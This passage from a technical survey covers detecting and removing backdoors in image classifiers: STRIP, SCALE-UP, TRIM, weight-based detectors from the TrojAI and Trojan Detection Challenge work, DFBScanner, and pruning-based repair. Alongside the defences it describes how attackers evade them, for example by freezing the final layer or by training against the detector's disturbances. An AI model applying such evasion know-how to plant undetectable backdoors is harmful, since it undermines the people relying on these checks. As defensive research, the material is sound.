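and treat an image with $D(x)$ near 1 as suspicious. Without knowing where the trigger is, the defender cannot disturb only "the rest". Most methods therefore disturb the whole image and rely on the trigger surviving better than the object.

Confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its answer on the original image. High confidence does not guarantee that the label will stay the same when another image is blended in. For example, a clear photograph of a frog may get a confidence of 0.99 and still lose its label when blended with a photograph of a truck.

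### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, disturb the image by superimposing others on it. For each incoming image $x$, the defender

1. draws $N$ images at random from a set of clean ones;
2. blends each of them with $x$, which gives $N$ disturbed copies;
3. runs the copies through the network and records the class probabilities;
4. computes the average entropy of these predictions;
5. flags $x$ if the average is at or below a threshold.

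With $M$ classes and $y_{n,i}$ for the probability of class $i$ on copy $n$, the average entropy is

$$H=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}H_n,\qquad H_n=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

Here are three possible predictions for one copy in a ten-class problem.

| Prediction | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.991 for airplane, 0.001 for each other class | 0.10 |
| 0.5 for frog, 0.5 for truck | 1.00 |
| 0.1 for every class | 3.32 |

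In the first row, the airplane term contributes $0.991\times0.013\approx0.013$ and the other nine contribute $9\times0.001\times9.97\approx0.090$. If all copies of an image give predictions like this, $H$ is about 0.10. A blend of a clean frog and a clean truck is more likely to make the network split most of the probability between two classes, as in the second row.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. They compute $H$ for many of these images, fit a normal distribution, and pick the value below which a chosen share should fall. This share is the false-alarm rate. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.27, and Gao and colleagues used 0.28. The near-constant image in the example would fall below the threshold. Very low false-alarm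 rates may be impossible to achieve, because the calculated threshold can be negative and entropy cannot. This happened on MNIST at a rate of 0.05%.

The formula averages the uncertainty of the separate predictions but does not compare their labels. If the network gave every copy a different label with near certainty, $H$ would be close to zero and STRIP would flag the image, even though nothing in it dominates the predictions. The method works only if the network's predictions for blended clean images are uncertain.

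Gao and colleagues tested small networks on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per case, using $N=100$ copies of each image. At a 1% false-alarm rate, STRIP detected every triggered image on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, but missed 1.85% of the MNIST images with a nine-pixel square. Ten copies were enough on the traffic signs, and the check then took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for classifying the image.

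They also attacked their own method by adding blended copies of triggered images to the training set with random labels. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and clean and triggered images now had similar entropies. But the clean images' entropies were above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32, and a defender would notice this when setting the threshold.

### SCALE-UP

STRIP needs the network's probabilities, which an online service may not reveal. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, use only the predicted label. (They are a different group from the Guo and colleagues who surveyed backdoor attacks in 2021.) Their method multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cuts off anything above the maximum of 1, and counts how many of the brightened copies keep the original label. With $\mathcal S$ for the set of factors, the score is

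$$\mathrm{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal S}\mathbf 1\big[f(n\cdot x)=f(x)\big].$$

An image's score is the fraction of its brightened copies that keep its label, so an image that keeps its label in four of five copies scores 0.8. Most clean images lose their labels as they turn white, while triggered ones tend to keep theirs. Guo and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which poisoned images become as common as clean ones, far above a 1% poisoning rate. A defender with some clean images of each class can adjust the score for classes whose images naturally tend to keep their labels. Running all the copies in one batch made classification only about 5% slower.

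How well SCALE-UP works depends on how the network prepares its input. *STEP* (2026) found that the method did no better than chance on audio, because audio networks usually rescale each recording separately, which cancels the multiplication. An image classifier that normalises each picture separately would presumably cancel it too.

An attacker who controls training can also penalise the network for assigning the target label to brightened images that contain the trigger. This reduced SCALE-UP's detection to chance in a test with BadNets, but it made the trigger fragile, and slight random noise then stopped many of the attacks.

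### TRIM

STRIP and SCALE-UP disturb everything at once. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, remove one region at a time and watch for a change of label. Their method, TRIM, needs no clean images and no access to the weights. It has five steps:

1. A general-purpose segmentation program, the Segment Anything Model, divides the image into regions.
2. TRIM discards regions above a size limit, by default 25% of the image, because they probably show the main object or the background.
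3. It fills in each remaining region separately, either from neighbouring pixels or with an image generator.
4. It sends each altered image to the classifier and marks the region if the predicted label changes.
5. It fills in all the marked regions together and classifies the result.

The size limit is needed because filling in the frog in a clean image would also change the label. TRIM saves time by storing a description of every region it has tested and reusing the result when a very similar region appears.

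In the main tests, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy poisoned 10% of the training images, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ten ImageNet classes, and ran the defence with five random seeds. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels a side so that the program could segment them. TRIM cut the average success rate of five attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.9% to 3.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On the ImageNet classes, average attack success fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. One of the five ImageNet attacks succeeded only 10.5% of the time without the defence. For the other four, average success fell from 95.5% to 4.8%.

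On images of ImageNet size, segmentation took 0.53 seconds and one reconstruction with the image generator took 5.87 seconds. An image with about 50 regions reportedly took about 7 seconds in total, so TRIM presumably fills in many regions at once or skips most of them. With lighter programs, segmentation and filling each take about 0.02 seconds. After 1,000 images, stored verdicts meant that TRIM had to fill in only 10% of regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on the ImageNet classes.

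TRIM's settings can reduce clean accuracy by more than the averages suggest. In a separate test on ImageNet images, clean accuracy was 79.1% without the defence. With TRIM, it was 78.5% when the fraction of candidate regions selected for filling was 0.15, 62.0% at 0.35 and 38.2% at 0.50. Accuracy fell to 24.9% when TRIM treated regions as similar too readily. A defender with no clean images could not measure this loss.

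### Triggers that cover the whole image

Results on overlays conflict. Gao and colleagues put a Hello Kitty overlay with 70% transparency on CIFAR-10 images, and STRIP separated triggered from clean images perfectly. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, and Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, later found much weaker results when they tested STRIP and SCALE-UP on ResNet-18. The next table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, where 0.5 is chance, and includes results from the original SCALE-UP tests. The attacks in the last two rows work only on some source classes.

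| Trigger | STRIP, Guo and colleagues | STRIP, Hou and colleagues | STRIP, Le and colleagues | SCALE-UP, Guo and colleagues | SCALE-UP, Hou and colleagues | SCALE-UP, Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Blended overlay | – | 0.45 | 0.74 | – | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| WaNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| TaCT | – | – | 0.46 | – | – | 0.60 |
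| SSDT | – | – | 0.49 | – | – | 0.50 |

STRIP probably has trouble with overlays because blending weakens the trigger along with the object. If the blend gives each image half the weight, an overlay at $\alpha=0.2$ drops to 0.1, a strength at which Chen and colleagues' noise overlay hardly worked. An opaque patch would still have a strength of 0.5. If so, how well STRIP does depends on how faint an overlay the network responds to, which could explain why the three results differ so much.

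In all three studies, STRIP fails on WaNet's warp, probably because the edges of the second picture hide the slight displacements in the first. SCALE-UP does better on WaNet, but less well in the later studies than in the original. On traffic signs, Le and colleagues measured a score of 0.30 for SCALE-UP against WaNet, so warped signs mostly kept their labels less reliably than clean ones.

TRIM should have difficulty with an overlay too, since no small region contains it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that TRIM cut the success of a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 6.1%, but they describe the triggers in that comparison as 3 by 3 pixels, so the blended one was probably a small translucent patch. TRIM did worst on triggers that change with the image, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time.

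### Triggers that need a source class

A backdoor that works only on some source classes needs both the trigger and the features of one of those classes. Disturbing the object removes the class features, so the trigger no longer determines the prediction, and STRIP and SCALE-UP perform close to chance in the last rows of the table.

Gao and colleagues had already found the weakness in a CIFAR-10 network with seven source classes. Triggered and clean images differed visibly in average entropy, but a threshold set from clean images alone could not reliably separate them.

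Le and colleagues propose TED++, which follows an image through the layers and checks at each one whether its activations lie close to those of clean images with the same predicted label. This method does not rely on dominance. With five clean images per class, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on both source-class attacks on CIFAR-10, and 0.79 on the one they tried on Tiny ImageNet. It requires access to the network's activations, which a user of an online service does not have.

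### Clean images that dominate

Some clean images also keep their labels when disturbed. For example, brightening does not change a pure black-and-white picture, because black pixels stay at zero and white pixels are already at the maximum. Capping pixel values at the maximum can also hide a real trigger, since a white square disappears if the picture around it turns white.

Hou and colleagues measured how often SCALE-UP raised false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 images under eight attacks. It flagged between 19% and 29% of clean images from the other classes, but between 54% and 94% of those from the target class. If "airplane" is the target label, most real airplanes could set off the alarm. This is probably because the network tends to predict the target label for strongly altered images in general, and real airplanes already have that label.

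IBD-PSC avoids the cut-off by scaling the network instead of the image. It makes five versions of the network, multiplying the learned scale and offset of the last several normalisation layers by 1.5, and flags an image if their average confidence in the original label is above 0.9. With BadNets, this flagged 0.2% of clean target-class images, compared with 73% for SCALE-UP, but with WaNet it flagged 69%. *RPP* (2026) reports that STRIP and SCALE-UP detect far fewer poisoned images when some classes have many more training images than others.

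### DTInspector

Prediction confidence can also help if the defender has the training data. *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that an effective backdoor makes the network unusually confident on poisoned training images. The gap is small. In one BadNets test with an attack success rate of 85%, average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned images and 0.92 on clean images with the same label.

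Their method, DTInspector, amplifies this gap. For each label, it takes the 50 training images with the highest confidence and the 50 with the lowest. It then learns a small patch that makes the network give the high-confidence images some other label, and pastes that patch onto the low-confidence images. For a clean label, the patch has to hide or outweigh ordinary features, so it usually changes the labels of the low-confidence images too. For a target label, most of the high-confidence images carry the trigger, and the easiest way to change their labels is to cover it. That patch has little effect on low-confidence images without a trigger. The transfer ratio, the share of low-confidence images whose label changes, is therefore abnormally low for the target label. DTInspector looks for such a label using the same kind of outlier test as Neural Cleanse, with a threshold of 3.5.

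Wang and colleagues tested DTInspector against six attacks on CIFAR-10, traffic signs, faces and an ImageNet subset. The attacks included BadNets, Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, Barni and colleagues' stripes and a trigger hidden in the image's frequencies. DTInspector gave the right verdict in 20 of 21 combinations of attack and dataset. It failed on faces with a reflection as the trigger, because the reflection covered the middle of the face and a patch there changed the label of clean faces too. It also detected a BadNets backdoor limited to one source class. The tests favoured DTInspector because Wang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate until each attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, which also raises the model's confidence.

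DTInspector examines a model and its training data, so it cannot screen incoming images. Its result does not depend on observing an attacker use the trigger.

### What a flagged image shows

Once its threshold is set, STRIP wrongly flags a fixed share of clean images, whether or not the network has a backdoor. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives 10,000 clean images a day gets about 100 false alarms. If an attacker sends ten triggered images that day and STRIP catches them all, only about one alarm in eleven is real. Wang and colleagues also got false alarms when they ran STRIP on training data. It flagged 163 images in unpoisoned CIFAR-10. After they added 250 poisoned images, it flagged 225 images, 65 of them clean.

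Gao and colleagues take a flagged input as a sign that the network is very likely backdoored. A single flag is too weak for that conclusion, because an adversarial patch or a strong ordinary feature can also dominate a clean network's prediction. Many flags with the same predicted label would be better evidence, but the results on clean target-class images show that even these may not come from triggers. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) had to combine SCALE-UP's scores over a set of test images to judge a whole model.

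A long period without alarms is not evidence that the network is clean, since the attacker may not have used the trigger yet, or may have chosen one that does not dominate the network's prediction. Guo and colleagues point out that rejecting a flagged image stops one attack but leaves the backdoor in place. The check therefore has to run for as long as the network is in use.

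## Finding a backdoor in neurons and weights

Trigger reconstruction and input checks both run the network on images. A defender can also examine the network's neurons and weights directly, using few or no images. These methods assume that a network needs many channels to recognise a frog but only a few to detect a fixed trigger. Those few channels should react unusually strongly to the trigger, and training them to override the rest of the image should also leave a statistical pattern in the weights.

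### Two measures of a channel

Let $F_k(x)$ be the map that channel $k$ produces for image $x$, and let $G$ be the stamping function. The trigger-activated change of the channel is its average reaction to the trigger over a set $D$ of clean images:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert F_k(G(x))-F_k(x)\rVert_2 .$$

Calculating it requires $G$, so it is mainly useful to researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. A defender could substitute a reconstructed trigger, but that trigger may activate different channels from the real one.

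The channel Lipschitz bound requires neither the trigger nor any images. It limits how much a channel's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. For a single neuron with weights $w$ and constant $b$,

$$|\phi(w\cdot a+b)-\phi(w\cdot a'+b)|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert a-a'\rVert ,$$

because setting negative values to zero never increases a difference. The bound is therefore the length of $w$. A neuron with 512 weights of 0.05 has a bound of 1.1, and raising just one of those weights to 3 increases it to 3.2. For a convolutional filter, the usual estimate arranges the weights in a matrix with one row per input channel and takes its largest singular value, adjusted for any normalisation layer that follows.

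A defender looks for channels whose bound is far above the average for their layer, and may then prune them. A high bound shows that some input could make the channel react strongly, but that input may not contain the attacker's trigger. Attacks also leave traces of different sizes in the parameters. In Tajalli and colleagues' comparison, BadNets and WaNet left much larger traces than Grond.

### The target label's row in the final layer

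The final layer has one row of weights per class. Training on stamped images keeps adding the trigger's features to the target label's row, so that row should accumulate unusually large positive weights if the activations entering the layer are never negative. Reese and colleagues describe a method from UC San Diego that adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the highest sum and the next by the range of all the sums. If the sums run from −3 to 8 and the second highest is 2, the result is 6/11, or about 0.55.

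Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, tested a detector based on this signal on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks. It found 64% of the backdoors and flagged 11% of the clean networks. On GoogLeNets trained on traffic signs, it found every backdoor with no false alarms, but on MNIST it found only 15% and flagged 45% of the clean networks. One reason for the uneven results is that training can favour the target label in other ways. In a ResNet-18 with a blended overlay, the target label's row had an ordinary average weight, but the constant added to its score was the highest of all the classes.

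### Detectors trained on other networks

The sizes of a network's wetensors can help reveal a backdoor, even when their average does not. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoored networks have larger weights overall, which might be expected because they have to react strongly to a small mark. They used ResNets from TrojAI's September 2022 round and measured the size of each tensor (one block of weights, such as all the filters in a layer) as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The averages for clean and backdoored networks overlapped so much that a threshold was right only half the time. A classifier that received each tensor's size separately was right for 64% of the networks it had not seen.

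A defender can train a classifier to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Each training example is a network already known to be clean or backdoored, represented as a list of numbers. These numbers can be the weights themselves, summary statistics of each layer, or the network's outputs on a set of chosen inputs.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which such detectors did very well. Its detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored, divided equally among MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and traffic signs. A third of the networks came with labels for training. The triggers were patches and overlays. To make the backdoors hard to detect, the organisers trained clean networks further on the trigger, with added loss terms that kept them similar to clean networks.

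For a final round, they made 1,000 MNIST networks with a method that a contestant had designed to evade detection. The table gives the AUROC for separating backdoored from clean networks. ABS looks for neurons that can force a label when stimulated, and MNTD trains a classifier on networks' outputs for chosen inputs.

| Detector | Detection track | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
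| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.629 | 0.490 |
| Best entry | 0.9998 | 1.000 |

The winner of the detection track computed simple statistics of each layer's weights and trained small models on them for three of the four datasets. One of the two teams with a perfect score in the final round applied a time-series classifier directly to the weights. A backdoor that evades known detectors may therefore be easy for a new one to find. Locating the trigger was much harder. In a separate track, the best entry's predicted patches overlapped the real ones by only 28% on average (shared area divided by combined area).

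### The linear weight classifier

Huster and colleagues asked whether a flat boundary can separate clean from backdoored networks when every weight is a coordinate. A separate classifier handles each architecture, because the weights of two networks must correspond. The method works as follows:

1. Prepare each tensor. If all the networks started from one pretrained model, subtract that reference model's weights. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation, so that differences in overall scale do not dominate.
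2. If the networks started from different random weights, sort the values within each tensor.
3. Select tensors. Train a small classifier on each tensor alone, test it on networks left out of its training, and keep the 25 best tensors.
4. Select weights. Compute how well each remaining weight separates the two groups by itself, and keep the 1,000 weights with the largest $\sigma_k=|\mathrm{AUROC}_k-0.5|$.
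5. Train a logistic regression on these 1,000 values $z$, which gives the probability of a backdoor as $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)})$.

Subtracting the reference model shifts every network by the same amount, so it cannot by itself make the groups easier to separate with a linear boundary. It does help when combined with normalisation. In a 2022 object-detection round, AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 without the subtraction.

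Sorting the weights in each tensor removes the effect of the arbitrary order of neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes, so the same coordinate can belong to unrelated neurons in two networks. Sorting turns both $(0.3,-0.1,0.2)$ and $(0.2,0.3,-0.1)$ into $(-0.1,0.2,0.3)$. The classifier then compares, for example, the largest weight in each tensor, but sorting discards that weight's original position.

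The next table shows the effect on networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge and from TrojAI's September 2022 round.

| Networks | Common starting point | AUROC without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge: MNIST, five-layer CNN | no | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge: CIFAR-10, residual network | no | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Challenge: CIFAR-100, residual network | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Challenge: traffic signs, vision transformer | no | 0.44 | 0.90 |
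| TrojAI: MobileNet | yes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI: ResNet | yes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI: vision transformer | yes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The challenge results are not directly comparable with those of the contestants, because the labels of the official test networks were not public. Huster and colleagues instead tested on a repeatedly held-out 10% of the 250 training networks for each dataset. The drop in score from sorting on the TrojAI networks is also uncertain, because a sorted version scored 0.99 on that round's hidden test set.

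The method generally needed about 50 example networks. With few examples and millions of weights, some weights separate backdoored networks from clean ones by chance. Suppose a defender has 96 networks, half of them backdoored, and 25 million independent weights unrelated to the backdoor. The best of those weights would still reach an AUROC of roughly 0.8 on these networks. Only a test on other networks can show whether the selected weights are related to the backdoor.

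### TrojAI's hidden models

TrojAI was built around such tests. In each round, teams could download a set of labelled networks to develop their detectors, which they then submitted as self-contained software packages to NIST, the US standards institute. NIST ran each detector on hidden networks in a virtual machine with no network access and returned the scores, so teams could not study the hidden networks by hand. The September 2022 image round had 288 networks for training and 216 in the hidden test set. NIST ran only the best detectors on a second hidden set of 216 networks.

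The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that gives every network a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores 0.69, and the early target was half that. The programme later switched to AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the networks.

Huster and colleagues' unsorted classifier, which detects backdoors from a network's weights, beat trigger reconstruction on the September 2022 image networks. It did little better than guessing in the February 2023 object-detection round, where the training and test networks had different distributions and triggers.

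The test team checked how well detectors transferred between three image rounds from August 2020 to February 2021. A detector from Arm and UC San Diego did well on the December 2020 networks it was built for and poorly on the other two rounds. Transfer improved for one team, whose February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 networks and reasonably well on the December ones. Three successive submissions from that team overfitted, doing very well on the training networks but poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training networks and better on the hidden ones. Scores on the first hidden set were not clearly higher than on the second, so teams do not seem to have exploited their repeated submissions. These comparisons covered whole detectors, some of which reconstruct triggers, so they do not measure overfitting in weight analysis alone.

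To find out which networks were difficult for detectors, the test team trained a decision tree to imitate each good detector and measured how much each property of a network affected the tree's output. The September 2022 round had 96 good detectors from six teams. Their accuracy was 76% on networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on the rest. Accuracy on backdoored networks was more than 20% lower when they had no trigger that recolours the whole image, such as an Instagram filter.

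Other findings were less stable. Detectors did worse on less accurate networks in the February 2021 round, but worse on more accurate networks in the September 2022 round. In the 2021 round, the share of images with the trigger changed detection accuracy by about eight points, but Reese and colleagues contradict themselves on whether a high or a low share makes detection harder. The analysis of that round covered only about 300 of some 900 million possible configurations.

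### Model size and spare capacity

Weight analysis worked poorly on large networks in TrojAI. According to Reese and colleagues, it worked best on smaller ones when the defender had reference models. In a test with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection accuracy fell as the networks grew. They offer two explanations. A large network can respond strongly to the trigger through many tiny weight changes, while a small one needs larger changes to individual weights. A larger network also gives the detector more features, so the detector needs more example networks to avoid overfitting. This second problem comes from the detector's training set, not the backdoor, and the test does not separate the two effects. They add that architecture matters too, since ResNets may show clearer signs of a backdoor than VGG networks.

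Manoj and Blum showed that a backdoor needs more capacity than the task itself requires, and Reese and colleagues argue that a network with little spare capacity cannot hide one well. They looked for this effect in toy networks that separated two classes of dots on a plane. Each network had six hidden layers of eight neurons, so each layer had $2^8=256$ possible states, depending on which neurons had positive outputs. The measure of inefficiency they used, calculated for each class, is higher when the network uses few of these states. With a planted backdoor, inefficiency fell by at least 0.45 for one class and rose by at least 0.70 for the other.

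This is weak evidence, because retraining the same network from new random weights already produced typical variations of up to about 0.46. For a backdoor in a more complicated spiral pattern, the differences were as small as 0.03. The measure also needs a clean network trained on the same data for comparison, which a defender rarely has.

Small networks are not always easier to check. In the September 2022 round, two teams using weight analysis had their lowest accuracy on MobileNet, the smallest of the three architectures. One team correctly judged 67% of the MobileNets and 95% of the ResNets, and the other correctly judged 77% of the MobileNets and 88% of the ResNets. Huster and colleagues' classifier scored 0.98 on the much larger vision transformers in that round. The sorted version of this classifier did worse on the small MNIST networks than on the residual networks for CIFAR-10.

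The supply of example networks probably matters more than these mixed results suggest. TrojAI's image classifiers each took 5 to 10 hours to train on a powerful graphics processor, so a set of 50 would take 250 to 500 hours. Researchers can train hundreds of MNIST networks in far less time. A good result from small networks alone therefore shows that defenders can detect a backdoor when they have many comparable networks, but it is little evidence that they could detect one in a single large model that is impractical to train 50 times.

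### DFBScanner

Yu and colleagues' detector, DFBScanner, uses only the final layer. For each class, it computes up to 62 indicators from that class's weights and constant. These include the average weight, the spread of the weights, the length of the weight vector, and its angle to the vectors of the other classes. DFBScanner averages the selected indicators into one score per class, then uses cosine similarity to compare the list of scores with the average list for clean networks. If the similarity is below a threshold, it reports a backdoor and names the class with the highest score as the target label.

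The detector needs example networks but no images. Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose the indicators and thresholds for each combination of architecture and dataset.

The tests covered twelve architectures, from a CNN with two convolutional blocks to a vision transformer. On a set of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, DFBScanner found 97.2% of the backdoors and flagged 1.0% of the clean networks. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, it again found 97.2% of the backdoors but flagged 4.2% of the clean networks. Each check took about one millisecond on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to load the network. Neural Cleanse took more than six minutes per CIFAR-10 network on a graphics processor.

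DFBScanner's detection rate varies widely between architectures, which the averages don't show. About 60% of the backdoored networks in the larger set classify traffic signs, and DFBScanner found 98% of the backdoors in those networks. On CIFAR-10, it found every backdoor in ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, but only 80% in VGG-16 and 66% in a six-layer CNN. Yu and colleagues suggest that when a network ends in several fully connected layers, the backdoor leaves a weaker mark in the last one, especially when there are few classes.

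An attacker who controls training can avoid leaving traces of a backdoor in the final layer. Yu and colleagues trained a clean network, froze its final layer, and planted the backdoor in the earlier layers. DFBScanner found only 12% of these backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The attack success rate dropped by eight or nine percentage points and clean accuracy by two or three, which many attackers would accept. An attacker who can only contribute poisoned images cannot use this method, because it requires freezing a layer during training.

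### Learning how the test models were made

A detector trained on known attacks may learn how the researchers produced their networks instead of what a backdoor looks like. This could have happened in the Trojan Detection Challenge. Its backdoored networks went through a second stage of training with special loss terms, and Mazeika and colleagues mention this stage only for the backdoored networks. A classifier could have reached a near-perfect score by recognising the extra training. Adding clean networks that went through the same stage without a trigger would test this.

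The linear classifier's failure in the February 2023 round and the poor transfer between the earlier TrojAI rounds both support the objection. In Yu and colleagues' tests, BARBIE, another detector that sets its limits from example networks, flagged 59% of the clean networks. They suspect that these networks, trained from many different random starting weights, varied more than BARBIE's limits allowed.

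Some detectors also seem to learn more than the details of one attack. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. They then trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. However, the same people had trained all the networks with the same two architectures, so only the trigger was new.

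When Yu and colleagues configured DFBScanner with a random half of the attacks, it still found 88% of the CIFAR-10 backdoors, compared with 90% when they used all of them. With new patch designs on CIFAR-10, it found 127 of 128 backdoors in four larger architectures, but only 8 of 32 in the six-layer CNN.

The most realistic test of DFBScanner mixed up to three backdoored networks into each group of clean ones with the same architecture and dataset. Without a threshold or an average from clean networks, DFBScanner looked for networks that differed from the rest of their group. With three backdoored networks per group, it found 51 of 54 and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. The choice of indicators may still have depended on known attacks, and the method requires most of the group to be clean. It could suit a website that hosts many versions of the same network, but not a user who has downloaded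 only one.

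## What it takes to remove a backdoor

A defender who finds a backdoor can discard the network and train a new one. But someone who downloaded the model often has only a few hundred or a few thousand clean images, which is too few for that. The alternative is to repair the network, usually by fine-tuning it (training it a little further), pruning some of its neurons, or both.

### Three meanings of removal

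A repair can succeed in three senses:

- the planted trigger stops working;
- no similar trigger works either;
- the network loses the internal route from the trigger's features to the target label.

Most studies test a repair only by measuring the attack success rate of the planted trigger afterward. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) points out that a very low rate doesn't necessarily mean the backdoor's features are gone. If they remain, a somewhat different trigger may still use them. Nobody can try every similar trigger, and checking whether the features remain in the network requires the real trigger, which a defender rarely has.

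### Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning

Clean images do not contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them does not directly train the network to ignore it. If a channel detects the trigger and stays near zero on clean images, its outgoing weights barely change, because each training step changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. Fine-tuning probably weakens such a backdoor mainly by changing the rest of the network.

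Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, tested repairs on backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on 90% of CIFAR-10. Each repair used 500 of the remaining clean images, equal to 1% of the training set. After fine-tuning with a step size of 0.01, a blended overlay trigger still had a success rate of 47.2%. Doubling the step size cut this to 10.2%, but left average accuracy on ordinary images 7.0 percentage points below its original level. Wu and Wang suggest that large steps destroy useful features and that 500 images are too few to relearn them well.

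Fine-Pruning, published in 2018, tries to remove the silent channels first. The defender

1. runs clean images through the network and records how active each channel in the last convolutional layer is;
2. prunes the least active channels, one after another, until accuracy on clean validation images drops noticeably;
3. fine-tunes what is left on clean images.

Pruning works if the channels that respond to the trigger do little else. If they also respond to ordinary images, the defender reaches the accuracy limit before pruning them. In Wu and Wang's tests, Fine-Pruning reduced accuracy less than fine-tuning alone but left more of the overlay's backdoor in place. The table gives the average accuracy loss over six attacks, in percentage points, and the attack success rate for five of them. The Input-Aware attack uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image.

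| Repair with 500 images | Accuracy lost | BadNets | Blended overlay | Input-Aware | Turner's clean-label attack | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Fine-tuning, step size 0.01 | 3.5 | 11.7% | 47.2% | 1.0% | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning, step size 0.02 | 7.0 | 3.0% | 10.2% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Fine-Pruning | 2.0 | 5.3% | 65.4% | 20.7% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
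| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% |

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Adversarial Neuron Pruning, Wu and Wang's method, looks for neurons that output zero on clean images but are easy to activate. Suppose a neuron's weighted inputs add up to 2.0 on a clean image and its bias is −2.5. The total is −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero. If we increase the weights by 40% and shrink the bias by 40%, the total becomes 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3, and the neuron activates without any trigger. When Wu and Wang searched for the most damaging changes of this kind, backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean one, and most of those mistakes were predictions of the target label.

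The method gives each of the $n$ neurons a mask value $u_k$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's weights. With $L$ for the loss on clean images, it solves

$$\min_{u\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha L(u\odot w,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n}L\big((u+\delta)\odot w,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the changes $\delta$ to the weights and $\xi$ to the constants that increase the loss most. The outer minimisation lowers the masks of the neurons responsible for that increase, while the first term preserves accuracy. Wu and Wang used $\alpha=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$, so the weights could change by up to 40% of their original size. They then pruned every neuron with a mask below 0.2 and left the others unchanged. For the blended-overlay backdoor, this removed 233 of ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons.

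Five hundred images are enough partly because the method adjusts only a few thousand masks, whereas fine-tuning adjusts 11 million weights. On a four-layer MNIST network, pruning two neurons in the second layer reduced the attack success rate to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.04%. Pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer worked less well, with an attack success rate of 4.42% and accuracy of 92.48%.

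However, the result depends on the settings. The main tests used one step for the inner search. With ten steps and the same $\varepsilon$, the overlay's success rate after repair was 31.3% instead of 0.5%, because too many neurons looked suspicious. A defender cannot measure this rate without the trigger, so Wu and Wang recommend tuning $\alpha$ on a known attack such as BadNets. This tuning worked for the overlay in their tests.

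### Neural Attention Distillation and trigger unlearning

Neural Attention Distillation, published in 2021, fine-tunes the backdoored network using a second network, the teacher, which has been trained on clean images. Both networks process the same clean images, and the backdoored network learns to predict the right labels and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image a layer responds most strongly. This is meant to suppress responses that only the backdoored network has.

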